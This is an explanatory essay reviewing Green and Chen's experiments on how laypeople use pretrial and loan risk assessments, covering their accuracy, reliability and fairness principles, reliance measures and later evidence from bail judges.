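# Green and Chen on the Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making

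## The three principles and the experiment built to test them

Before a bail hearing, judges in many American courts receive a score that estimates how likely the arrested person is to miss a court date or face a new arrest if released. One common tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses nine facts about the person's age, current charge and criminal record. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a flag for violence, according to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the pretrial-reform project Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR). The judge may then release the person, attach conditions such as a cash bond or electronic monitoring, or order detention until trial. The score is one input among several, and the judge always makes the final decision, according to *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, an explainer from the Arnold Foundation,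 which is behind the tool.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen, then at Harvard, call a decision "algorithm-in-the-loop" when a model informs a person who has the final say. In their 2019 paper, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, they asked what would make such a decision ethical and responsible, and whether people who decide with an algorithm's advice meet that standard. They proposed three principles (accuracy, reliability and fairness) and tested them in an online experiment with 1,888 participants, who consistently met only the accuracy principle. The algorithms were risk assessments, which predict the probability of a bad outcome such as a missed court date or an unpaid loan.

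The term "algorithm in the loop" reverses the older "human in the loop." In a human-in-the-loop system, people help the algorithm by labeling photos for it to learn from or by correcting its mistakes, and success means a better model. At a bail hearing, the algorithm helps the judge with tasks people do poorly, such as finding patterns in large datasets, and success means a better decision by the judge. Everyday usage is looser, and many people would call the judge a human in the loop. Green and Chen (2020) therefore argued in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* that evaluators, who had usually measured the algorithm's decisions, should measure the person's. An accurate model may do little good if judges ignore it, and it may do harm if they follow it more for some defendants than for others.

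### The 2018 experiment

The three principles come from an earlier experiment that Green and Chen ran in June 2018 and reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants whom courts had released before trial, and estimated the chance that each one would miss court or be arrested again. A control group of 250 saw only the profiles, while the other 304 also saw a risk assessment's prediction. The profiles for both groups came from the same 500 defendants, so Green and Chen could compare predictions about the same defendant made with and without the risk assessment.

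The algorithm's advice improved people's average score from 0.756 to 0.786, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. But the algorithm alone averaged 0.807, so people got only part of the benefit it could have given them. Only 23.7% of the aided participants beat the algorithm over their 25 cases, while 64.1% did worse.

Participants also could not tell how good the advice was. Each saw a different set of defendants, so the algorithm's average score varied from 0.69 to 0.91 between participants, but their ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to its score. More confident participants tended to score lower. Participants did have a fair idea of how much they had relied on the algorithm.

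The algorithm's influence also varied with the defendant's race. Green and Chen measured this influence on a scale from 0, where people stayed at the unaided prediction, to 1, where they moved all the way to the algorithm's. When the algorithm predicted a higher risk than unaided people did, its influence averaged 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, a 25.9% stronger influence for black defendants. When it predicted a lower risk, the averages were almost equal (0.61 and 0.60). Green and Chen use the term "disparate interactions" for responses to the same algorithm that differ with the race of the person being judged.

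The 25.9% figure calls for caution because it is a ratio of influences, and the underlying gap of 0.14 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.25. The advice raised predicted risk by 7.7 percentage points for black defendants and 6.4 points for white defendants, a difference of about 1.3 points. But participants also predicted a higher risk than the algorithm did more often for black defendants (30.0% of predictions) than for white defendants (22.0%). Some of this gap arose because participants added risk for prior arrests and convictions, which the algorithm had already counted and which were more common among the black defendants in the data.

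### Accuracy, reliability and fairness

Green and Chen turned these concerns into requirements on the person who uses the algorithm. They call them desiderata.

The accuracy principle is that people who use an algorithm "should make more accurate predictions than they could without" it. Green and Chen consider this their most straightforward requirement, because better prediction is usually the reason for introducing an algorithm. The standard is fairly low because it compares people with their own unaided performance. The 2018 participants would have met it even though they were less accurate than the algorithm.

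Reliability has two parts. People should "accurately evaluate their own and the algorithm's performance", and they should also "calibrate their use of the algorithm to account for its accuracy and errors". The second part amounts to leaning on the algorithm more where it is right and less where it is wrong, or calibrated reliance for short. Green and Chen give several reasons for the principle:

- Someone who cannot tell how accurate either prediction is has no sound way to combine the two.
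- Guidance on risk assessments commonly treats the override, a decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation, as an essential safeguard, and a useful override requires the person to notice an error.
- Algorithms tend to err on unusual cases, and datasets often represent minority groups poorly, so uncorrected errors may fall unevenly.
- People who cannot evaluate a decision may feel less responsible for it, and others may hold them less accountable.

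The fairness principle requires that people's interactions with the algorithm be "unbiased with regard to race, gender, and other sensitive attributes". It rests on the ordinary idea that decisions should be free of prejudice, and Green and Chen thought it especially urgent after what they had seen in 2018.

This work draws partly on research on procedural justice, the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result. In 1980 the social psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules by which people may judge a procedure. According to Bobocel and Gosse's *Procedural Justice* (2015), a fair procedure treats people consistently, suppresses bias, uses good information, allows mistakes to be corrected, reflects the concerns of everyone affected and fits prevailing ethical values. Green and Chen cite Leventhal for the view that decisions should be accurate,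 fair, consistent, correctable and ethical.

Green and Chen do not match their principles to his rules one by one, but the resemblance is fairly clear. Their accuracy principle is narrower than his accuracy rule because it concerns the quality of a prediction rather than a decision. Their fairness principle resembles his rule against bias. Reliability is the loosest fit. Its closest counterpart is correctability, which Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), describes as the existence of opportunities to correct unfair or inaccurate decisions. That suggests an appeal, whereas Green and Chen want the decision maker to catch the algorithm's error before it does any damage.

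Green and Chen's three principles leave out Leventhal's rule about the concerns of those affected. Tyler calls it representation, the degree to which the parties can take part in the process. He interviewed 652 Chicago residents about recent dealings with the police or the courts and found that the opportunity for representation contributed independently to whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly. A bail decision could satisfy all three principles without the defendant having a chance to speak.

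Green and Chen acknowledge that their principles leave much out. They describe them as a starting point and allow that other considerations may come first in some contexts. The largest omission is whether an algorithm should be used in the decision at all and, more fundamentally, whether the decision is part of a just practice. If pretrial detention based on predicted behavior is wrong, a judge who detains people accurately, reliably and without racial bias still does wrong. The principles also omit legal guarantees, such as a defendant's right to hear and challenge the claims against them, and the frequent legal preference for treating people as individuals rather than applying statistical generalizations, even accurate ones.

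### A person who always copies the algorithm

The case of someone who enters the algorithm's number every time shows how the principles relate to one another. In the 2018 experiment, 10 of the 156 participants who described their method said they did this. One explained that the algorithm was "probably smarter than I am". These 10 scored 0.81 on average, higher than the average for any other method.

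The copier satisfies the accuracy principle whenever the algorithm predicts better than she would alone. She also satisfies the fairness principle, because she never departs from the algorithm and so adds no racial bias of her own. But her predictions reproduce any bias in the model. With 50% as the threshold for predicting a violation, the 2018 model had a false positive rate of 7.0% for black defendants and 4.6% for white defendants. The fairness principle covers how a person responds to the algorithm, so it does not address this kind of disparity.

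She fails the reliability principle, at least in part. She may well be right that the algorithm is better than she is on average, but she follows it as closely when it is badly wrong as when it is right. If a defendant missed an earlier court date because he was in the hospital, and the model's data include only the absence, she repeats the model's mistake.

Someone who cared only about accuracy would tell her to go on copying the algorithm. On a task where the algorithm usually does better than people and they cannot pick out the exceptions, using independent judgment tends to reduce accuracy. Green and Chen would object that courts keep a person in charge because they expect that person to check the algorithm, which she does not do by copying it. The disagreement depends largely on whether people can learn to recognize the algorithm's errors, perhaps with a better presentation of its advice.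 The 2019 experiment tested several presentations.

### Two models and 600 cases

Green and Chen built one risk assessment for pretrial release and another for loans. They designed both to resemble the tools in use rather than to be the best possible models.

Green and Chen built the pretrial model from US Department of Justice records of felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large urban counties. They limited the data to adults who had been released before trial, were recorded as black or white, and had complete records, which left 47,141 defendants. Of these, 29.8% violated the terms of their release by missing court, being arrested again, or both. The model used five features: age, type of offense, number of prior arrests, number of prior convictions, and any previous failure to appear. Green and Chen left race and gender out of the model, as developers commonly do, but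 included both in the profiles that participants read because judges see this information in practice.

The loan model used 206,913 loans that Lending Club issued in 2015 and that borrowers had since repaid or defaulted on (25.9% defaulted). Its seven features were the applicant's income, credit score and home ownership, and the loan's size, interest rate, length and monthly payment. The data did not include race or gender, so Green and Chen could test the fairness principle only in the pretrial setting.

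Green and Chen measure the quality of each model by its AUC ("area under the curve"). For the pretrial model, this is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who violated the terms of release gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen defendant who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The pretrial model scored 0.66, so it put roughly one pair in three in the wrong order, and the loan model scored 0.71. The pretrial model's AUC is comparable to those of the PSA and COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment that American courts use. The pretrial model was also well calibrated, which is distinct from calibrated reliance. Its predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies, so about 30% of the defendants with a predicted risk of 30% went on to violate.

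Participants saw cases from a pool of 300 defendants or 300 loans. The pools included only people who had been released or had received a loan, because predictions about anyone else could not be checked against an outcome. The results therefore do not apply to people whom a judge detained or a lender turned down. In the full pretrial data, 33.1% of black defendants and 25.6% of white defendants violated pretrial release, but in the pool of 300 the figures were 39.9% and 21.3%. The racial gap in outcomes was more than twice as wide in the pool, which is relevant to the fairness results because the measures of bias compare averages by race without adjusting for outcomes.

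### Participants and conditions

Green and Chen ran the experiment on Mechanical Turk in March 2019. After they excluded people who failed the attention checks or needed too many attempts at a comprehension test, 1,156 participants remained in the pretrial setting and 732 in the loans setting. Each judged 40 randomly chosen cases on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. About seven in ten had a college degree, but the participants on average rated their familiarity with criminal justice and lending between "slightly" and "moderately". Green and Chen warn against treating these laypeople's behavior as direct evidence of how judges or loan officers behave.

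Within each setting, chance determined which of six conditions a participant entered.

| Condition | What participants saw | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The profile alone | Represents decisions before risk assessments existed |
| RA Prediction | The profile and the risk assessment's prediction as a number | Represents the usual way of presenting a risk assessment |
| Default | The same, with the algorithm's prediction already filled in as the answer, which participants could change | Resembles systems that presume the algorithm's answer and require judges to justify an override |
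| Update | The profile alone; then, after a first prediction, the algorithm's number and a chance to predict again | Makes people consider the case before the advice; earlier research had found that such structure improves decisions |
| Explanation | The profile, the prediction and a list of the features that pushed it notably up or down | Answers widespread calls for explanations, and might prevent double counting |
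| Feedback | The profile and the prediction; then, after each answer, the actual outcome | Offers a form of training, which many regard as essential for users of risk assessments |

Baseline is the control for testing whether advice helps at all, and RA Prediction is the control for testing whether a different presentation does better than the usual one. Default and Update build on habits that people had reported in 2018. Of the 156 participants who described their method that year, 79 had started from the algorithm's number and adjusted it, and 58 had formed their own view first.

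Only participants in the Feedback condition learned how each case turned out. Participants in the other conditions had to assess the algorithm's accuracy, and their own, from the profiles and their existing beliefs about crime or credit. This made the test of the reliability principle demanding but perhaps realistic, since a judge does not find out at the hearing whether a defendant will return to court.

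### The prediction score

To grade the predictions, Green and Chen used a version of the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts of events that either happen or do not:

prediction score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The prediction is a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. If a borrower does not default, a participant who predicted a 0% risk of default scores 1. A prediction of 50% is off by 0.5, which is 0.25 when squared, so it scores 0.75. A prediction of 100% scores 0. Because the error is squared, a confident mistake lowers the score much more than a hesitant one.

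Participants earned a flat $2 plus five cents times the score on each of their 40 predictions, so that a perfect record would have brought another $2. This rule rewards honesty. Suppose that a participant believes a borrower has a 30% chance of defaulting. If she says 30%, she can expect to score 0.79 on average. Rounding down to 0% lowers the expected score to 0.70, and hedging at 50% lowers it to 0.75. In general, for someone who believes that the chance is *q* and reports *p*, the expected score is

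1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)²

Only the last term depends on what she reports, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Green and Chen explained the payment in the tutorial and asked about it in the comprehension test.

The formula also shows why the scores bunch together. Even a participant who knew every borrower's true risk would average less than 1, because of the term *q*(1 − *q*), and one who knew very little could still score fairly well. Someone who answered 30% for every case in the 2019 pools would average about 0.78 on the defendants and 0.81 on the loans. In the 2018 experiment, the same answer would have scored about 0.79, slightly more than the average for people who read each profile and saw the algorithm's advice, though choosing 30% would have taken some luck or knowledge.

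## What the experiment found on accuracy, reliability and fairness

### Accuracy

Almost every way of presenting the algorithm's advice improved people's predictions, but no condition matched the algorithm alone. To compare conditions, Green and Chen calculated the gain of each one, which is the share of the distance between unaided people and the algorithm that people cover when they see its advice:

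gain = (condition's score − Baseline score) / (algorithm's score − Baseline score)

In the pretrial setting, the Baseline group scored 0.750 on average and the algorithm scored 0.803. Participants in the Update condition, who answered once before seeing the algorithm's number and once after, averaged 0.782. Their gain, as a share of the algorithm's improvement over the Baseline group, was (0.782 − 0.750) / (0.803 − 0.750), or about 0.60.

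| Condition | Pretrial score | Pretrial gain | Loans score | Loans gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.750 | 0 | 0.757 | 0 |
| Feedback | 0.751 | 0.01 | 0.779 | 0.33 |
| RA Prediction | 0.774 | 0.46 | 0.802 | 0.68 |
| Update | 0.782 | 0.60 | 0.813 | 0.82 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 1 | 0.823 | 1 |

Green and Chen published these gains, but calculating them from the published scores gives slightly different values, such as 0.85 for Update in the loans setting. The Default and Explanation conditions beat Baseline, but neither differed significantly from RA Prediction, the usual presentation. Telling people which features had pushed a prediction up or down therefore had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

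The evidence that Update outperformed RA Prediction is weaker than the evidence that it outperformed Baseline. Update led RA Prediction by 0.008 in the pretrial setting (p = 0.041) and 0.011 in the loans setting (p = 0.019). Four presentations were compared with RA Prediction in each setting, and neither result would meet the threshold of 0.0125 set by a strict correction for four comparisons. However, Update ranked first in both settings, and the gains of the five aided conditions were highly correlated between the two (0.96).

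Green and Chen also estimated how much better or worse the algorithm would have to be for RA Prediction to produce the same scores as the other conditions. It would have to be about 0.9% better in the pretrial setting and 1.4% better in the loans setting to match Update, and 2.5% and 2.9% worse, respectively, to match Feedback. Changing the presentation therefore affected scores about as much as a modest change in the model, and most of the range between Update and Feedback came from Feedback lowering scores.

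Most of the Update group's improvement appeared before participants saw the algorithm's prediction for each case. In the pretrial setting, their first answers averaged 0.772, against 0.750 for the Baseline group, which worked from the same profiles. This difference was about two thirds of the total improvement in the pretrial setting, and the equivalent share in the loans setting was about three quarters. Green and Chen attribute this to training, since each participant had seen the algorithm's predictions for earlier cases. First answers improved over the 40 pretrial cases and, in the loans setting, rose sharply after the first loan case.

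Answering 30% every time would have scored well above Baseline and close to Update's final scores, so participants may have mainly learned from the algorithm's numbers what a typical risk looks like. If so, people can meet the accuracy principle without much skill at distinguishing higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

Feedback hurt performance because participants overreacted to the outcomes. In the pretrial setting, 42.9% of first answers in this condition matched the algorithm's number, but only 26.4% of later answers did. After the first case, participants moved toward the ends of the scale, and answers of 0% became 1.8 times as common for defendants and 2.8 times as common for loans. Each outcome was a yes or a no, and many participants apparently began to predict in the same way, which the prediction score penalizes heavily. This is evidence against showing people outcomes one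 at a time. Other training might work better, such as telling participants how many of the defendants they had rated at 30% went on to violate.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) misreport the accuracy finding in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. They write of Green and Chen's pretrial participants that the algorithm's score "did not improve the accuracy of their decisions", but they cite the 2018 experiment, in which the advice raised participants' average score. The claim is also wrong about the 2019 experiment, except for the Feedback condition in the pretrial setting.

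### Reliability

Green and Chen tested how well participants could evaluate their own performance and the algorithm's. In the exit survey, participants rated the algorithm's accuracy and their confidence in their own decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. Green and Chen then used regression within each condition to estimate whether more confident participants had scored higher, and whether participants who rated the algorithm highly had seen it do well on their 40 cases.

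For calibrated reliance, they compared the algorithm's influence on each prediction with its score on that case. They defined influence as

influence = (*p* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*)

where *p* is the participant's prediction, *r* is the algorithm's and *b* is the unaided prediction. In most conditions *b* is the Baseline group's average for the same case, but in Update it is the participant's own first answer. Suppose the Baseline group averaged 30% for a defendant and the algorithm predicted 50%. A participant who saw the advice and answered 40% went half the way, so the influence is 0.5. Green and Chen left out cases where *r* and *b* were less than five percentage points apart, because dividing by a tiny gap gives unreliable results.

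A positive relationship would have been the desired result on every test. These are the statistically significant ones:

| Relationship | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence and the participant's own score | None | Negative in Default and Update |
| Rating of the algorithm and its score | Negative in Update | Negative in Default and Update |
| Influence and the algorithm's score on the case | Negative in RA Prediction, Explanation and Feedback | Positive in Explanation |

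The experiment tested 30 relationships across five conditions and two settings. Nine were significant, but eight of those were the opposite of what was desired. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results among 30, so the negative ones are hard to dismiss as noise. The one positive result came from the Explanation condition in the loans setting, where people relied more on the algorithm when it was more accurate. The same condition had the opposite result for defendants.

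### Could anyone have passed the reliability tests?

A participant could fail these tests without making any mistake. Green and Chen do not raise this serious objection, but it follows from the tests' design and some arithmetic.

Participants all rated the same algorithm, so its measured accuracy differed between them only because each happened to draw a different set of 40 cases. Much of that difference was luck. If a defendant's true risk is 30%, then 30% is the best possible prediction, yet it scores 0.91 if he complies and 0.51 if he does not. The standard deviation of the score is about 0.18 for one such case and 0.03 for an average over 40. For comparison, the gap between unaided people and the algorithm was 0.053 in the pretrial setting.

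The 2018 experiment allows a rough check of this reasoning. If only luck separated the participants, their averages over 25 cases each would have a standard deviation of about 0.037, and the averages of some 300 participants would range from roughly 0.70 to 0.92. Green and Chen observed a range of 0.69 to 0.91.

Participants outside the Feedback condition didn't see outcomes, so they had almost no way to know whether the algorithm happened to be unusually accurate on their cases. They could have noticed that predictions near 0% tend to score better than predictions near 50%, but this is weak evidence. The survey question was also about the algorithm's accuracy in general, which was the same for everyone, so a sensible participant's answer should hardly have depended on which cases they were given.

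This objection applies less to the confidence test, because people differ in skill as well as luck, and the regression adjusted for how well the algorithm had done on the same cases.

The test of calibrated reliance has a different problem. The loan profiles contained exactly the seven features that the model used, so a participant with no other information could do no better, on average, than copy a well-made model. The algorithm's influence on her would be 1 in every case, regardless of how good its prediction turned out to be. She would fail the test because her reliance didn't vary with the quality of the predictions. In the pretrial setting, the profiles added only race and gender to the model's features. Using race to correct the algorithm might have helped with calibrated reliance, but would have conflicted with the fairness principle.

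This reasoning explains the null results better than the negative ones. The negative results may come from participants' reluctance to follow the algorithm to very low predictions. Those predictions score well on average, so this reluctance would produce a negative relationship even if participants had no view about which predictions were good.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make a general version of this criticism in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers can attribute poor performance to bias only if participants received the information a rational agent would need to find the best response. Someone who takes an umbrella after a forecast of rain has made a reasonable decision even if the day stays dry. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flawed behavior, only 10 met this standard in at least one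 condition. Green and Chen's experiment does well on one part of this standard, since participants knew how their answers would earn money, but most of them never saw how the algorithm's predictions compared with outcomes.

Green and Chen could reply that participants in the Feedback condition saw outcomes and also failed. By the exit survey, they had seen 40 predictions and their results, yet their ratings of the algorithm had no significant relationship to its score. This answers much of the objection about evaluation, but less of the one about calibrated reliance, because knowing how earlier cases ended does not reveal which of the next predictions will be wrong.

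The other reply is that the experiment was meant to test an ability that human review depends on. If reviewers who have only the model's information cannot identify its errors, that is a reason to doubt the review, whoever is at fault. I think this reply succeeds for those reviewers, but it narrows the finding. Participants had no information that the model lacked, such as a hospital record explaining a missed court date, so the experiment cannot show how well people would use such information.

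### Relying too much and choosing the wrong cases

The dispute is partly about what good reliance means. Researchers often define it as accepting an AI's recommendations when they are correct and rejecting them when they are wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this definition doesn't distinguish following the AI too often or too rarely overall from following it on the wrong cases.

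They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. The appropriate level is that of a rational decision maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each is to be right, and picks the one with the better expected payoff. Guo and colleagues then divide the shortfall in a person's score into two losses:

reliance loss = (*R* − *M*) / (*R* − *A*)

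discrimination loss = (*M* − *B*) / (*R* − *A*)

*B* is the person's actual score, and *R* is the rational decision maker's. *A* is the score from always following the better of the two sources, and *M* is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person does. "Discrimination" here means telling good advice from bad, not racial discrimination.

Suppose two reviewers, Ann and Bob, each disagree with an algorithm in 100 equally important cases. The algorithm is the better choice in 80 of them and the reviewer in 20. Ann follows the algorithm 80 times, which is the right number, but picks those cases at random. She can expect to make the better choice 68 times (64 when she follows and 4 when she overrides). Bob follows it only 50 times, always when it is the better choice, so he makes the better choice 70 times. Ann's whole loss is discrimination loss, and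 Bob's is reliance loss. Bob needs to trust the algorithm more, but more trust alone would not help Ann tell which cases to override. Both would do better by always following the algorithm, which would give them the better choice 80 times.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, on questions from a law school admission test, participants relied on the AI too much, but this accounted for little of their loss. Most of it came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. In another, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted rearrest. Those who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction at once, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Update may have worked similarly, since it raised accuracy without producing calibrated reliance.

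In the third experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision maker gained little from their answers. Green and Chen's loans setting likely has a similar design problem, because people and the model had the same information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a way to check for it by measuring whether the human's and the AI's decisions each contain information that the other has not used.

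Guo and colleagues' framework does not apply directly to the 2019 experiment. It models a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, which they acknowledge suits continuous predictions poorly. Green and Chen's participants could give a prediction anywhere between the two, or outside them. Only the Update condition recorded what each participant would have predicted alone.

### Fairness

Green and Chen looked for disparate interactions in two ways. The influence disparity is the algorithm's average influence on predictions about black defendants minus its average influence on predictions about white defendants. They calculated it separately for cases where the algorithm predicted a higher risk than the unaided prediction and cases where it predicted a lower one, because following the algorithm hurts defendants in the first case and helps them in the second. The deviation disparity compares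 how people's predictions differed from the algorithm's. It is the average of *p* − *r* for black defendants minus the same average for white defendants, so a positive value means that people adjusted the algorithm's prediction upward more for black defendants.

In the pretrial setting, the only one with demographic data, Green and Chen tested for bias by race but not by gender, although the fairness principle covers both.

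When the algorithm predicted the higher risk, it influenced people more for black defendants than for white defendants in all five aided conditions. In RA Prediction, its influence averaged 0.50 for black defendants, meaning that people moved halfway to the algorithm's prediction, and 0.12 for white defendants. This difference of 0.38 was as large in Feedback but only 0.07 in Update. The difference was statistically significant in RA Prediction, Feedback and Update, but not in Default or Explanation. When the algorithm predicted the lower risk, its influence was greater for white defendants in every condition, but the difference was significant only in Update, where it was 0.05.

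The deviation results point the same way:

| Condition | Average deviation, black defendants | Average deviation, white defendants | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | +1.3 | −2.8 | 4.1 |
| RA Prediction | not given | not given | 2.3 |
| Update | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The gap was significant in every condition except Update, which narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.053).

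Update did best on both measures, but the fall in influence disparity from 0.38 to 0.07 probably overstates its advantage. In Update, *b* is the participant's own first answer, so influence disparity excludes any racial bias already in that answer. In the other conditions, *b* is an average over different people. Deviation disparity doesn't use *b*, so its fall from 2.3 to 0.6 points is the fairer comparison.

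A deviation gap does not prove that people's predictions were less accurate for black defendants. In the pool of 300, black defendants violated the terms of release almost twice as often as white defendants. If the algorithm, which did not use race, set its predictions too low for the black defendants in this pool, raising some of those predictions would have made them more accurate. Under the fairness principle, adjusting a prediction because of race is still a bias, even when it improves accuracy.

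The gap also does not prove that people were responding to race. Only 4.4% of pretrial participants reported taking race into account, and 2.2% reported deliberately ignoring it. Black defendants in the pool had an average of 2.8 prior convictions, and white defendants had 1.3. If participants ignored race but double-counted convictions by adding one percentage point to the algorithm's number for each one, their predictions would rise by an average of 2.8 points for black defendants and 1.3 for white defendants, a gap of 1.5 points.

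The 2018 data contain evidence of both routes, the indirect effect of double counting and a direct response to race. Green and Chen found that deviations from the algorithm had no significant link to race once they accounted for criminal history, age and type of offense. But when the algorithm predicted the higher risk, it had more influence for defendants with more prior convictions, and also more for black defendants with the same record. The 2019 results do not separate the two routes, which matters because a warning against double counting might reduce the indirect effect but would do little about a direct response to race. The Explanation condition came close to such a warning by listing the features behind each prediction, and its deviation gap was still significant.

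## Evidence from judges, caseworkers and later experiments

Green and Chen's participants were laypeople who predicted what defendants and borrowers would do. A judge has to make a decision about the defendant, weighing the risk of release against the person's liberty, their ability to prepare a defense and the hardship for their family. Officials also have training, professional pride and information that a short profile leaves out. Any of these differences could keep the 2019 findings from applying in a courtroom.

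Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, accept this limitation but argue that experiments with laypeople can still give early warning of problems. They point to research in which judges showed many of the same cognitive and racial biases as laypeople. But they also cite ethnographers who found that judges often resist risk assessments because they dislike the idea of the tools replacing or surveilling them, a worry that people doing a short online task don't have.

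### From predictions to decisions

The same paper reports an experiment testing whether seeing a risk assessment changes how people weigh risk against other goals when they make decisions. Supporters of risk assessments usually assume that better predictions lead to better decisions, because officials remain free to weigh risk against other goals as they did before.

Green and Chen ran the experiment on Mechanical Turk in May 2020, with 1,040 participants in a pretrial setting and 1,100 in a setting about government loans for home improvement. These loans exist partly to help low-income applicants, so avoiding defaults is not the only goal. About half the participants in each setting saw the algorithm's predictions. Three quarters were deciders, who chose whether to release or detain 30 defendants, or whether to approve or reject 30 loans. The rest were predictors, who estimated the risk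 in 40 cases. Deciders did not also estimate risk, because asking them to would have prompted them to think about it. Instead, Green and Chen measured deciders' "perceived risk" in each case by averaging the estimates of predictors who had seen the same information.

The advice again improved predictions, raising the average prediction score from 0.72 to 0.75 for defendants and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loans. The average perceived risk of a loan fell from 38.5% to 24.3% with the advice, but participants rejected about as many applications with it (23.1%) as without it (22.1%). For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, Green and Chen estimated that the advice raised the chance of rejection from 8.7% to 18.8%. In the pretrial setting, the advice made decisions more sensitive to perceived risk. It lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30% and raised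 it by 8.7 points at 60%.

Green and Chen then simulated what would have happened if the advice had changed only the predictions. By this estimate, the change in how people weighed risk raised the loan rejection rate from 14.9% to 23.2%. It also widened the gap between the detention rates of black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Detention fell by 3.0 points for black defendants and 4.9 points for white defendants.

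The size of these effects depends on how closely the predictors' estimates match what the deciders believed. Predictors earned a bonus for accuracy and deciders did not, so the deciders may have paid less attention to the algorithm's number. If the loan deciders had ignored it completely, they would have rejected as many applications as people without the advice, but Green and Chen's method would have assumed that they shared the predictors' much lower estimates of risk. The deciders would then have looked more averse to risk even if their attitude to risk had not changed. They did not ignore the advice entirely, because changes in rejection rates partly tracked changes in perceived risk from one applicant to the next. But partial inattention would still exaggerate the effect.

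Green and Chen also describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one. This suggests that advice can shift professionals' decisions unequally, though the experiment could not distinguish whether the judges changed their estimates of risk or the weight they gave to risk.

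Other experiments are more favorable to feedback than the 2019 one, in which showing people outcomes lowered their scores. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) compare experiments in which laypeople predicted reoffending without an algorithm's help. People did considerably better in the experiment that told them the outcome after each case than in those that did not. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a synthesis of research on people working with AI, reports that outcome feedback can help people assess both their own accuracy and the AI's. The 2019 scoring rule penalized participants for moving toward 0% and 100%, which a task that asked only for a yes or a no would not have done. Their result may therefore reflect the scoring rule as much as a general weakness of feedback.

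### Judges who override the algorithm

The most detailed evidence on working judges comes from Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The recommendations still affected their decisions. The release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detain.

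To find out whether the overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues had to deal with two problems. The first is that judges differ in leniency, and a judge who releases more people may see more misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) without being any worse at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

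The second problem is that some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's shift system, which assigned judges to cases almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released is close to what it would have been if everyone below that score had been released. They plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a range of score cutoffs.

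Angelova and colleagues estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone. Among those the judges actually released, the figure was 15.9%, slightly worse than random release would have produced. Compared with the algorithm at the same release rates, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 69% did worse than random release. The 69% figure is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14.1 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges.

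The other 10%, or about six judges, did better than the algorithm. The estimates are too imprecise to identify these judges reliably. Luck does not seem to explain the differences between judges, since their results in the first half of their cases helped predict their results in the second half. The better judges did not differ noticeably in experience, gender, race or political affiliation, but former police officers were less likely to be among them.

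The better judges also overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked, such as a defendant's address or a pretrial officer's note about a threat to a victim. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating factors such as a threat, which predicted more. They also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

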